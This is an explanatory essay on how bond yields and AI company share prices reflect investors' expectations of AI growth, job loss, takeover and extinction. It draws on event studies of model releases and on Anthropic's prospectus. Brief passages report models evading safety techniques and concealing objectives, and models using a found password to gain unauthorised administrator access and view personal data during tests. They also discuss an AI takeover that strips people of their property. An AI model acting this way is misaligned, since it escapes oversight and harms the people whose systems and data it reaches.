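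In this model, interest rates can rise even as people save more, because capital earns an ordinary return and also gives its owner a claim on future AI labour. Suppose $100,000 of capital earns 3% a year and would also secure AI labour worth $200,000 if AI arrived. If the chance of AI arriving this year is 5%, that claim is worth $10,000 on average, or another 10%. The owner would therefore want interest of about 13% to lend out her money instead of holding capital.

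In Maresca's baseline scenarios, where shares are proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. The return on productive capital falls at the same time, because households keep buying it to increase their future share.

US interest rates in 2026 were far outside that range. Investors may not expect transformative AI soon, or they may not believe that present wealth will determine who controls it. The second possibility is reasonable, since governments could tax the gains or AI developers could keep them. The model is most useful for showing that expectations about ownership can affect interest rates as much as expectations about growth.

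A later model by Maresca strengthens the warning because it gives the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Households in the model own different assets. As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, AI shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets, and those who buy safe bonds may become poorer even as the economy booms, so they save more.

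In their 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues played down this kind of objection. They argued that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so a rich minority's wish to spend more now would dominate. They also doubted that an economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. That doubt does not apply to growth of 11%, and the argument about wealth depends on the rich minority trading safe bonds. If the minority mostly holds shares, worried workers may set the price of bonds.

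### Telling bliss from extinction

Even a jump in real yields to 10% would not show whether investors expected unlimited abundance or extinction. Andrews and Farboodi point out that money might be worthless after unlimited abundance, just as it would be after extinction. A bond's payments would then be worth nothing to its owner in either future, so a given probability of either would have the same effect on the bond's yield.

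Share prices may not distinguish explosive growth from extinction, because a boom could lower them, as the prospect of extinction would, by raising the rate at which investors discount future profits. If dividends grow with the economy forever, a share is worth 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividend. With γ = 2 and ρ = 1%, that is about 33 times at 2% growth and about 3 times at 30% growth. With γ = 1, faster growth raises r and g equally, so the ratio does not change. A fall in the whole stock market alongside a rise in real yields would be compatible with either future. An AI developer that captured a large part of the boom could still become more valuable, so its shares are more informative than a broad index.

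Low real yields also raise AI companies' valuations. Increasing the discount rate from 10% to 13% would cut the present value of Anthropic's cash flows after year ten by 44%. If bond investors started to expect explosive growth and real yields rose, Anthropic would need much higher profits to keep its current valuation.

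## How do bond yields move when new AI models are released?

Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields tended to fall in the weeks around major AI releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. According to the interest-rate equation, yields should rise if a new model makes investors expect faster growth. Economists have since proposed several explanations, which differ on whether investors see these releases as good or bad news for the economy.

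An effect this small would be invisible in the level of yields. An event study instead measures how a price changes around many dates on which the same kind of news arrived. The Federal Reserve may be responsible for a fall in yields around one AI release. But other news should raise yields about as often as it lowers them, so it is a less likely cause of an average fall around 30 releases.

A Treasury bond pays nothing extra if AI succeeds, so its yield should change only if investors revise their view of the whole economy or of the US government as a borrower.

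### The releases and the method

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four companies because their models most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people compare different models' answers.

They measure yields from 15 or 30 trading days before each release to the same number of days after it. The windows start early because outsiders often see a model before the public does. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

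The windows overlap a great deal, since 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025. With the longer window, an average trading day belongs to more than two of them. To deal with this, Andrews and Farboodi treat the change in yields on each day as a sum:

Change in yield on day t = Σ α₍ₜ₋τ₎ + other news

The sum Σ runs over every release date τ whose window includes day t, and αⱼ is the average effect of a release on the yield j trading days later (or earlier, if j is negative). On 8 August 2025, for example, the formula adds α₁ for GPT-5, released one trading day earlier, to α₃ for Claude Opus 4.1, released three trading days earlier. The total effect of a release is the sum of all the αⱼ in the window. The method assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

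Two tests check whether chance could explain the result. In the permutation test, a computer draws 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and repeats the calculation for each set. If 2% of the random sets produce a fall at least as large as the real one, the two-sided p-value is about 0.04, meaning that a result at least this extreme in either direction would have about a 4% probability if AI releases had no effect on yields.

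The permutation test treats release dates as random within a year, but laboratories may rush out a model when a rival releases one. The time-shift test therefore keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the yield data forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days. This requires 199 trading days of data after the last release date used, so the test excludes the eight releases after 7 July 2025.

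### Good news and bad news

A release can also disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi separate good news from bad using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. One of these forecasts is of when a single AI system will first pass a demanding set of tests, including a Turing test, tests of general robotic abilities and knowledge exams. Andrews and Farboodi count a release as good news about the speed of AI progress if the median forecast moved earlier in the weeks around it. There were 17 good-news releases and 13 bad-news ones.

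The table gives p-values corrected for testing many bonds at once. Results with p-values below 0.05 are usually considered unlikely to be due to chance.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 good-news releases | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 bad-news releases | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

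The evidence is fairly strong for good-news releases and much weaker for all 30 releases together. For each test, doubling the smaller of the two windows' p-values gives a single p-value that covers both windows. For good-news releases, this is 0.014 with the permutation test and 0.06 with the time-shift test. For all 30 releases, it is 0.078 with the permutation test and 0.16 with the time-shift test.

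Yields start to fall about 10 to 15 trading days before a release and are still lower 30 trading days after it, when the measurement ends. TIPS yields follow the same pattern as ordinary Treasury yields, so a change in expected inflation can't fully explain the fall.

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other does not prove that the groups differ. A third test therefore ranks all 30 releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved. Over 15 days, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.6 for 10-year TIPS, so yields tended to fall more when forecasters began to expect AI sooner. Over 30 days, the correlation drops to about 0.2, which could easily be chance.

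### Checks on the result

Andrews and Farboodi repeat the analysis in several ways. The results below are for good-news releases and ordinary Treasuries.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop any one release date | Similar falls, at least marginally significant at some points in the window |
| Drop any two or three dates | Yields still fall, but some combinations remove the statistical significance |
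| Control for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news | Yields still fall, significantly at longer maturities |
| Draw the random dates from Fed meetings, technology conferences, economic reports or Treasury auctions | Still significant at long maturities |
| Analyse 2022–23, 2024 and 2025 separately | Yields fall in all three periods, with less precision |
| Add 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek | Yields still fall, with weaker significance |

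The first check matters because Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4, and investors rushed into government bonds for reasons unrelated to AI. The pattern remains without the GPT-4 release date.

The separate result for 2025 is also reassuring, because most of that year's releases were new evidence. The original analysis covered 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, according to MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*. In the same article, Andrews said he had thought the analysis might show rising growth expectations and called the fall in yields "very, very surprising", so the two economists were evidently not looking for this result.

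### How large a change in beliefs?

Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model to infer a change in beliefs from the fall in yields. They look at real forward rates, the inflation-adjusted interest rates investors can lock in today for periods that begin at least ten years from now. Around an average release, these rates fell by 0.098 percentage points relative to ordinary dates.

The interest-rate equation multiplies expected growth by risk aversion. With a risk aversion of 2, a release would have to lower expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points (0.098 / 2) to lower yields by 0.098 points. The yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters, has no multiplier, so it would have to fall by the full 0.098 points to have the same effect. Smaller falls in both could also add up to that effect.

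Greater uncertainty about long-run growth could also lower rates, but its effect builds up over time and should be largest for the most distant years. The forward rates fell by about the same amount at every horizon, so Andrews and Farboodi conclude that uncertainty played little part. Their test concerns the growth of the whole economy, so it does not rule out that people became more worried about their own jobs.

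The changes look implausibly large when added up. Over 30 releases, they amount to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in the annual growth of consumption per person, which is most of its normal rate. Alternatively, they amount to a fall of 2.93 percentage points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome. Investors would have needed to start with a probability at least that high, equivalent to a 59% chance over thirty years. But long-term TIPS yielded only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so the combined contribution of impatience, growth and uncertainty to the interest rate would have had to be negative.

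Share prices are another difficulty. Suppose shares cost 70 times their yearly dividend, which is roughly typical of the S&P 500 in these years. The discount rate then exceeds dividend growth by 1.43 percentage points. If the discount rate fell by 0.098 points because extinction seemed less likely, share prices should rise by about 7%. If it fell because growth would be 0.049 points lower, they should still rise by almost 4%, since the discount rate falls by more than dividend growth. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting movement in either the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares. Share prices are noisy, but an average rise of 7% should have been visible.

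### Is extinction less likely, or growth slower?

An ordinary Treasury and an inflation-protected one (TIPS) that pay out on the same day would both be worthless after human extinction, so a change in that risk alone should move both prices by the same proportion. Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary Treasuries gained value relative to TIPS around model releases, and the difference was marginally significant at maturities of nine years or more. Less fear of extinction therefore cannot fully explain the price changes, although it could have contributed alongside a fall in expected inflation.

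It would also be odd if fear of extinction fell most when forecasters decide that powerful AI is coming sooner. A release might both reassure people about safety and impress them, but someone would have to show that the good-news releases did both. Surveys that ask investors about extinction and growth separately, before and after a release, could help.

Lower growth expectations are also hard to reconcile with faster AI progress, unless investors expect AI to do more harm than good. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that people may fear labour market disruption, stagnant consumption and more inequality, but said she had no specific evidence for this. If model releases made investors this pessimistic, professional forecasters would probably lower their growth forecasts too.

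### Do the people who buy bonds lose from AI?

In Maresca's 2026 model, bond yields can fall while expected growth rises, because the buyers of safe bonds may become poorer during an AI boom.

Suppose a worker believes there is a small chance that AI will cut her consumption by 40%. With a risk aversion of 2, a dollar in that future would be worth 1 / 0.6², or about 2.8 times as much to her as it would otherwise, so she will pay more for a bond that pays out then. A shareholder who expects AI to triple his consumption values a dollar in the same future at a ninth of what he otherwise would, so he is willing to sell her the bond. If there is a limit on how much he can borrow to sell her more bonds, her fear raises their price even though average consumption rises.

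The price of a 30-year bond has to rise by about 3% to lower its yield by 0.1 percentage points. In this example, a release would have to raise the worker's probability of the bad outcome by 1.7 percentage points. Seventeen such releases would take that probability from zero to about 37%. That is a big change in three years, but much easier to believe than the sums in the simple model.

Maresca's own results may support the theory less than this example does. His abstract, published by Marginal Revolution, describes the effect on yields as "negative and muted" at all maturities. He predicts a much bigger change in the equity premium, from 6% to over 20%.

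Household data could test this explanation. If it is right, workers in jobs exposed to AI should save more and buy more safe assets after impressive model releases, while shareholders should not. Yields alone cannot distinguish this explanation from a related model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, in which the wealthy winners from AI do the extra saving.

### Could AI make government debt safer?

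*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, The Two Cents, 2026) argues that yields may fall because investors expect faster growth. The government repays its debt out of future taxes. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises with it, but much government spending does not. That makes the government's bonds safer, so investors accept a lower yield.

The paper's estimate starts from Congressional Budget Office figures. If productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care, by only $43 billion. The paper then applies the calculation to faster growth over thirty years and finds that an extra 0.1 points a year would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, to the value of the government's $32 trillion of debt. The gain would be roughly twice as large without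 the higher real interest rates included in the calculation.

The Two Cents puts the resulting fall in yields at about 0.7 percentage points in one passage and 1.01 points in another. In an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days around the 17 releases. To explain that fall using either estimate from The Two Cents, each release would have to raise expected growth by only about 0.01 points a year. The other explanations all require larger changes in beliefs.

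The explanation depends on Congress not spending the windfall. Kung and colleagues point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. If AI moved income from wages to profits, which the government often taxes more lightly, the economy could grow quickly without the debt becoming much safer.

Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of safer debt in the price of insurance against a US government default and found no strong pattern. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because these insurance prices don't respond systematically to news about US deficits either, although Treasury yields do (Lustig 2026, *America's Risky Debt*). Bad fiscal news raises yields by increasing expected inflation and the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds, and by making investors less willing to pay for the convenience of Treasuries.

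Corporate bonds provide a better test, because the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should widen after good AI news if only government debt became safer. Andrews and Farboodi found a slight, statistically insignificant narrowing, though AI may also make some companies safer. Comparing Treasuries with other rich countries' government bonds, converted into dollars, would be a cleaner test. US yields should fall more than foreign yields if the cause is the American tax system, but not if investors everywhere want to save more.

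| Explanation | Change needed per release | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | 0.049 points less growth a year | Lower growth forecasts after releases |
| Less chance of an extreme outcome | 0.098 points less probability a year | Equal percentage gains for all bonds that pay on the same date |
| Bond buyers expect to lose from AI | About 1.7 points more probability of a 40% loss (in the example) | More saving by workers in exposed jobs |
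| Safer government debt | About 0.01 points more growth a year | Treasuries gaining on other safe bonds |

### Open and closed models

Björkegren studied the releases of 24 closed-weight and 23 open-weight models and found a difference that most of these explanations don't easily account for. The 30-year Treasury yield fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. When he pooled all 47, the effect was close to zero.

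If that is right, the sums in the simple model are large partly because it leaves out open models. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the fiscal explanation, because a good open model should raise growth and tax revenue too. Metaculus forecasts moved in much the same way around both kinds of release, so the open releases were not simply worse news about AI progress.

Björkegren suggests that open models let many more companies build their own AI systems. Unlike the big technology companies, which have had plenty of cash, these companies may need to borrow, and more borrowing raises interest rates. He also suggests that investors may expect the gains from open models to go to different people, which fits Maresca's model quite well. If a closed model enriches a few shareholders and an open one spreads the gains more widely, bond buyers have more to fear from the closed one.

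The rise around open releases is less certain than the difference between open and closed releases. The rise has p-values between 0.04 and 0.08, and in some of Björkegren's checks he could not distinguish it from the ordinary trend. The difference is 0.27 to 0.30 points, with p-values below 0.01.

He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought AI forecasts forward and releases that pushed them back, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. His sample, unlike theirs, ends in August 2025 and includes many open models. When he split the releases by both openness and type of news, yields fell most after closed models with good news, but the estimates were extremely imprecise because each group had only a handful of releases.

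### Why don't yields rise after bad news?

Yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases, even though bad news about AI should raise them if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On a second Metaculus question, whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the disappointing releases and 1.3 points around the good ones, so the disappointing releases may just have been weaker good news.

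This works better for the early releases than for the later ones. The probability on the second question had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further, so we can learn little from it about the 16 releases in 2025. In Kung and colleagues' model, faster growth helps bondholders more than slower growth hurts them, but the difference is far too small to matter for changes of about 0.01 points in growth.

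The average fall in yields across all the releases is also puzzling, because investors knew that new models were coming. If their expectations were right on average, good and bad surprises should roughly cancel out. Either AI surprised them in the same direction for three years, or something else that happened around the same dates caused some of the fall.

The timing is consistent with that second possibility. Yields began to fall two or three weeks before the releases, earlier than METR's week of access to GPT-4.5, though leaks and rumours may have reached investors sooner. Leaks before the window opened would make the measured effect too small, so they do not explain the pattern away. They still make it harder to attribute the fall to AI, because almost anything else that happened in those weeks could have contributed.

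### Do the 2026 releases show the same pattern?

The closest thing to an update is *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* (2026), from the investment manager PIMCO. It counts 43 release days since January 2023 for the four laboratories and DeepSeek. Andrews and Farboodi list 36 for the same five companies up to December 2025, so PIMCO's count may include several from 2026.

PIMCO tracks the real interest rate that investors expect for the five years starting five years from now. This rate rose by about one percentage point over the whole period, despite falling by a total of about one point on the release days. PIMCO estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields came from a lower term premium, the extra return investors get for holding a long-term bond. That would fit either safer government debt or greater demand for safe savings.

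PIMCO does not report how often 43 random days would produce a similar fall. If the rate typically moves by 0.06 points a day, random moves over 43 days would usually add up to a rise or fall of about 0.4 points, so a fall of one point would be unusual but possible.

No published test seems to cover the 2026 releases alone yet, and one would have to allow for technology companies' heavy borrowing to build data centres. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that this borrowing partly explained why Treasury yields were higher in June than at the start of the year. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) is more doubtful about this effect, because investors have begun to demand higher yields from many of these companies, so their bonds compete less directly with Treasuries.

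If an impressive model encourages companies to announce more data centres, their borrowing to build them could raise yields within the same few weeks. A study of 2026 might then find no fall in yields even if investors still reacted to AI as they had before. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare releases followed by large bond sales with releases that were not, and there may not be enough of either in 2026 alone.

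## How do futures that harm people affect the price of AI shares?

AI could kill people, take their property or take their jobs. These harms do not all move the price of AI shares in the same direction, because the price depends on whether the company pays its shareholders afterwards and on how much they would value the money.

| Harm | Value of an extra dollar afterwards | What an AI share pays | Effect of a higher probability on the share price |
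|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | None | Nothing anyone can spend | Lower |
| A takeover that people survive without their property | High, if money still buys anything | Nothing | Lower |
| Workers lose their income while property rights hold | High for people who live on wages | Possibly much more than usual | Often higher |

### Extinction

Money paid to shareholders after human extinction adds nothing to today's share prices, because nobody would be left to spend it. This would be true even if AI systems kept Anthropic running and credited $100 trillion to its shareholders' accounts.

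Unlike the risk of extinction, the risk of a lesser disaster raises the price of safe assets. Suppose a bond pays $1 next year and, ignoring interest, would cost $1 today if there were no risk of disaster. If there is a 1% chance of a depression that halves everyone's consumption, a buyer with a risk aversion of 2 values a dollar in the depression four times as highly as usual, so she will pay 0.99 + 0.01 × 4, or $1.03, for the bond. If the 1% chance is of extinction instead, she will pay only 99 cents.

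For shares, the effect of extinction risk builds up over time. By the constant-growth formula, 1/(r − g), a share costs 20 times its next yearly dividend if the required return r is 8% and dividend growth g is 3%. A constant yearly risk of extinction, δ, has almost the same effect as a higher discount rate:

P/D = 1 / (r + δ − g) = 1 / (0.08 + 0.01 − 0.03) = 16.7

A 1% yearly risk therefore lowers the price by about 17%, all else fixed.

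| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of extinction within 30 years | Price divided by dividend |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 19.6 |
| 0.5% | 14% | 18.2 |
| 1% | 26% | 16.7 |
| 2% | 45% | 14.3 |
| 5% | 79% | 10 |

News about AI rarely changes only one thing. If the breakthrough that added the 1% risk also raised a company's dividend growth from 3% to 4%, its shares would still cost 20 times the dividend, so investors could become much more afraid without the price changing.

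The risk would be hard to find in past returns too. Someone who buys at 16.7 times the dividend earns 9% a year, 6% from dividends and 3% from growth, for as long as humanity survives. Someone who buys at 20 times the dividend earns 8%. Economists can only study returns from a world that survived, so they could easily mistake the extra percentage point for a reward for ordinary business risk.

### Comparing AI shares with other shares

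As with the two kinds of Treasury bond, a change in extinction risk alone should move the prices of any two payments due on the same date by the same proportion. Andrews and Farboodi show this with a simple equation. Let Y and Y′ be the two payments, V their prices today, and M the weight on a dollar:

V(Y) / V(Y′) = E[M × Y | M > 0] / E[M × Y′ | M > 0]

The condition M > 0 limits both averages to futures in which money still has value. The probability of reaching such a future affects both prices equally, so it cancels out.

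Suppose an AI developer will pay its shareholders $30 in 2040 and a supermarket will pay its shareholders $10, and a dollar in 2040 would be worth $0.40 today if humanity were certain to survive. With a 90% chance of survival, the payments are worth $10.80 and $3.60 today. With an 80% chance, they are worth $9.60 and $3.20. The developer's payment is worth three times as much as the supermarket's in both cases.

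AI shares lose more value than other shares if extinction is most likely in the futures where AI is most powerful, because AI companies would have earned the most in those futures. In the next table, an AI share pays $9 if AI becomes powerful and $1 if it stalls, while a supermarket share pays $1 either way. For simplicity, a dollar has the same weight in every future that people survive.

| | No extinction risk | 10% risk unrelated to AI | 10% risk, only from powerful AI |
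|---|---|---|---|
| AI stalls, people survive | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| AI becomes powerful, people survive | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Extinction | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Value of the AI share | $5.00 | $4.50 | $4.10 |
| Value of the supermarket share | $1.00 | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| AI share divided by supermarket share | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

The last column is consistent with the equation. The ratio falls because, among the futures that people survive, the proportion with powerful AI has dropped from 50% to 44%. An analyst who saw only the lower ratio could not tell whether investors feared extinction or had become more doubtful that AI would succeed.

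Timing also matters for whole companies, because their profits arrive over many years. A 1% yearly risk of losing a payment cuts its value by 2% if it is due in two years and by 18% if it is due in twenty. At a 10% discount rate, the same yearly risk would cut the value of Anthropic's cash flows after year ten by about 19%, and those cash flows account for most of the company's valuation.

### Can anyone bet on extinction?

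The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who expect a catastrophe to trade on their beliefs, according to Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*. He reasons that if they are right, signs of trouble should move markets before the catastrophe. The column replies that there is little point in buying protection from someone who will not be around to pay.

Selling AI shares short doesn't solve this problem. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less. American brokers generally keep the money from the sale and require a further deposit of half its value, so someone who shorts $100 of shares has $50 less to spend while she waits. If humanity dies out before the price falls, she has given up that spending for nothing.

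A loan works better, because the borrower gets the money first. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity was still around in 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year after inflation. Anyone with a credit card can make a similar bet by borrowing, but lenders limit how much people can borrow based on their income and property. Pessimists can therefore have only a limited effect on interest rates or share prices.

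Cowen's argument is strongest for a danger that becomes visible gradually. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. If an AI system hid its intentions until it was ready to act, share prices might not fall before the harm occurred, and a short seller who had predicted it correctly would earn nothing.

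### A takeover that people survive

A share is a claim on a company's profits that courts can enforce. If AI systems controlled Anthropic's computers and bank accounts and no court could make them pay shareholders, the shares would be worthless, even if the shareholders were alive and badly needed the money.

There are human precedents for losing everything in this way. After the Russian revolution of 1917, the Bolshevik government nationalised the banks and large companies and repudiated the state's debts, and many investors survived but lost their investments.

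Such a takeover affects the price of an AI share in the same way as extinction. Neither future adds anything to the price, because shareholders would receive no payment after the takeover and a payment would have no value to anyone after extinction. A 1% yearly risk of either would lower the price of the share in the earlier example from 20 to 16.7 times its dividend.

The risks of extinction and AI takeover affect other assets differently. Fear of extinction lowers the value of all distant payments. Survivors of a takeover would be poor, so an investor who feared one should pay more for anything she expected to keep, perhaps a house or farmland. But it is hard to know what she would keep, since an AI system seeking resources might take land and energy first.

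She could not buy insurance against an AI takeover either. Insurance moves money from those who would be rich in some future to those who would be poor in it, and after a takeover the AI systems would be the rich ones. The Hindustan Times column calls them the natural counterparties for such a policy.

A takeover might be less complete than this. AI systems might find courts and contracts useful for trading with people or each other, and so keep them. If shareholders kept a fifth of their income on average, a 1% yearly risk would lower the share price to about 17.2 times the dividend instead of 16.7.

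### AI shares as insurance against AI

Job displacement differs from the other two harms because AI companies still pay their shareholders, and may pay them more than ever. People who fear for their jobs may therefore buy AI shares as insurance, which raises the price.

Chen models this idea, which comes from a 2012 paper by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, *Displacement Risk and Asset Returns*. They argued that innovation harms existing workers and companies, and that investors cannot fully protect themselves because much of the gain goes to innovators whose companies do not exist yet. Investors buy shares in today's growth companies as the next best protection, and accept lower returns on them.

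In Chen's version, the innovation arrives as a sudden "singularity", with the same small probability every year. A typical household buys listed shares but cannot buy the private stakes of founders and early investors. The economy otherwise grows by 2% a year, and the household has a risk aversion of 4 and values consumption next year at 96% of consumption today. Each singularity that people survive has these effects, with the figures for AI's dividends describing the first one:

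| | Effect of the first singularity |
|---|---|
| Total consumption | Rises by 50% |
| Household's share of total consumption | Halves |
| Household's own consumption | Falls by 25% |
| AI companies' share of all dividends | Rises from 15% to 32% |
| Dividends of AI shares | Become 3.2 times as large |
| Dividends of other shares | Become 1.2 times as large |

After the first singularity, the household values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as highly as before, and AI dividends are also 3.2 times as large. The first singularity therefore adds about ten times as much to the value of next year's AI dividend as an equally likely ordinary year does. For other shares, it adds about 3.8 times as much to the value of next year's dividend.

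The next table gives Chen's results for two cases, one in which singularities never cause extinction and one in which a fifth of them do.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, no extinction | Other shares, no extinction | Ratio | AI shares, 20% extinction | Other shares, 20% extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.2% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
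| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.8% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 17.4 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

If the yearly chance of a singularity without extinction is 1%, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares is twice that of other shares. Both ratios would be about 9.5 if there were no chance of a singularity, so the household's fear of a singularity raises the price of all shares, and of AI shares the most.

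Chen also gives a shorter formula, which puts AI shares at about 76 times their dividends in the 1% case instead of 26.5. The formula assumes that every singularity multiplies AI dividends by 3.2. This can't hold for repeated singularities, because AI companies would soon be paying more dividends than the whole economy. A second singularity would raise their share of dividends from 32% to about 46% and multiply their dividends by only 2.1. The table accounts for this, so its figures are more reliable.

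Almost all of the gap in valuation between AI shares and other shares comes from the household's fear that a singularity would reduce its share of consumption. If it kept its share, a singularity would make it 50% richer, so extra dollars would be worth much less to it. With a 1% chance of a singularity each year, AI shares would then cost about 9.1 times their dividends and other shares about 8.8 times, even though a singularity would still more than triple AI dividends.

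Extinction risk narrows the gap between the prices of AI shares and other shares because AI shares can insure the household only if it survives. If a fifth of singularities end in extinction, the price of AI shares in the 1% case falls by 23% and that of other shares by 10%. A takeover that wiped out shareholders would have the same effect on these prices. Fear of losing one's job therefore raises the price of AI shares, while fear of extinction or such a takeover lowers it, so the price could be high even if investors had a good deal of both fears.

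A believable promise to compensate workers would also weaken the demand for AI shares. Chen considers a tax on the AI owners' consumption after a singularity. If the tax rate is 30% and waste uses up 15% of the proceeds, his equations imply that the household's consumption rises by about 11% in a singularity instead of falling by 25%. If the chance of a singularity is 1% each year, AI shares would then cost roughly 14% more than other shares relative to dividends, instead of twice as much. The tax would not affect the dividends of listed AI companies, so their shares would fall only because people had less need for the insurance the shares provide against a singularity.

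### Can the model be trusted?

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote a short outline and a set of tests. AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generated the paper from these, and he corrected a few errors by hand. In a preface he wrote himself, he discloses several remaining problems, including that the agents overlooked relevant research, such as Andrews and Farboodi's study, and did not handle extinction carefully.

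One mistake is to set consumption after extinction to zero when it should be undefined. In the model, the less a household consumes, the more it values an extra dollar, so zero consumption would make a dollar infinitely valuable instead of worthless. This mistake does not affect the share prices, because the model also assumes that shares pay nothing after extinction.

A second error affects the paper's political result, that households who cannot insure themselves may want to block AI even when a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, but would not if they could buy shares in all AI companies. Chen says this proposition is incorrect as written and holds only without extinction risk. People who might die have a reason to block AI however well they are insured against losing their jobs.

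The main result does not depend on either claim. Solving the model's equations again for a 1% yearly chance without extinction gives the same ratios of 26.5 and 13.3. The mathematics is therefore sound, but this does not show that real investors behave like the household.

The evidence for that is thin. Chen notes that the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but he concedes that part of the difference comes from earnings growth. The insurance theory also predicts that AI shares should usually do worse than others, just as home insurance usually loses money for the homeowner. In the 1% case, AI shares return about 5.8% in a year without a singularity, and other shares return 9.7%. Even after counting the chance of a singularity, the averages are 7.3% and 9.9%. Years of outperformance therefore fit the theory only if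 investors have become steadily more afraid or something else drove the gains.

The model's share prices are also far below actual ones. The S&P 500 cost about 94 times its dividends in May 2026, while every kind of share in Chen's table costs less than 30 times its dividends. The model is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

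Anthropic told investors about dangers of all these kinds before it sold them shares. Its risk factors section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Nolan reports that Anthropic acknowledges concern about existential risk "within our organization". Anthropic also warns that its models increasingly carry out its safety research, so models that misbehave could undermine it.

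Some of the disclosures describe events that have already happened. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

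Readers cannot tell from these warnings how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. American investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so its lawyers have good reason to include remote dangers, and they do not have to give probabilities.

The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus did not visibly deter buyers. Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October, later marketed the shares at $70 to $78, and then sold them at $83 after increasing the size of the offering by about 19%, according to BOL News. This does not prove that investors dismissed the warnings. Amodei had spoken publicly about catastrophic risk for years, so anyone who took him seriously could already have lowered the price they were willing to pay.

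A smaller disaster would be easier to see in the share price, since both the company and its investors would survive it. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, says he worries far more about operational and security failures than about the end of humanity. His example is CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software update crashed millions of computers in July 2024. Its shares lost more than a third of their value within about two weeks and recovered within a year.

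Other companies' mistakes can also hurt Anthropic's shareholders. In a passage that Mint quotes, Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any leading AI developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring stricter regulation. Even a buyer who completely trusts Anthropic's safety work should therefore value the shares somewhat lower to account for the chance that a rival is careless.

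### Who would pay for a disaster?

Shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, so a company's share price leaves out most of the cost of a very large disaster. If there were a 1% chance that Anthropic's models would cause $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $100 billion. If the resulting lawsuits bankrupted the company, shareholders would lose the $1.5 trillion it was worth at listing, so their expected loss would be $15 billion. Victims or taxpayers would bear the other $85 billion of expected damage. The shareholders' expected loss would be the same if the damage were $100 trillion.

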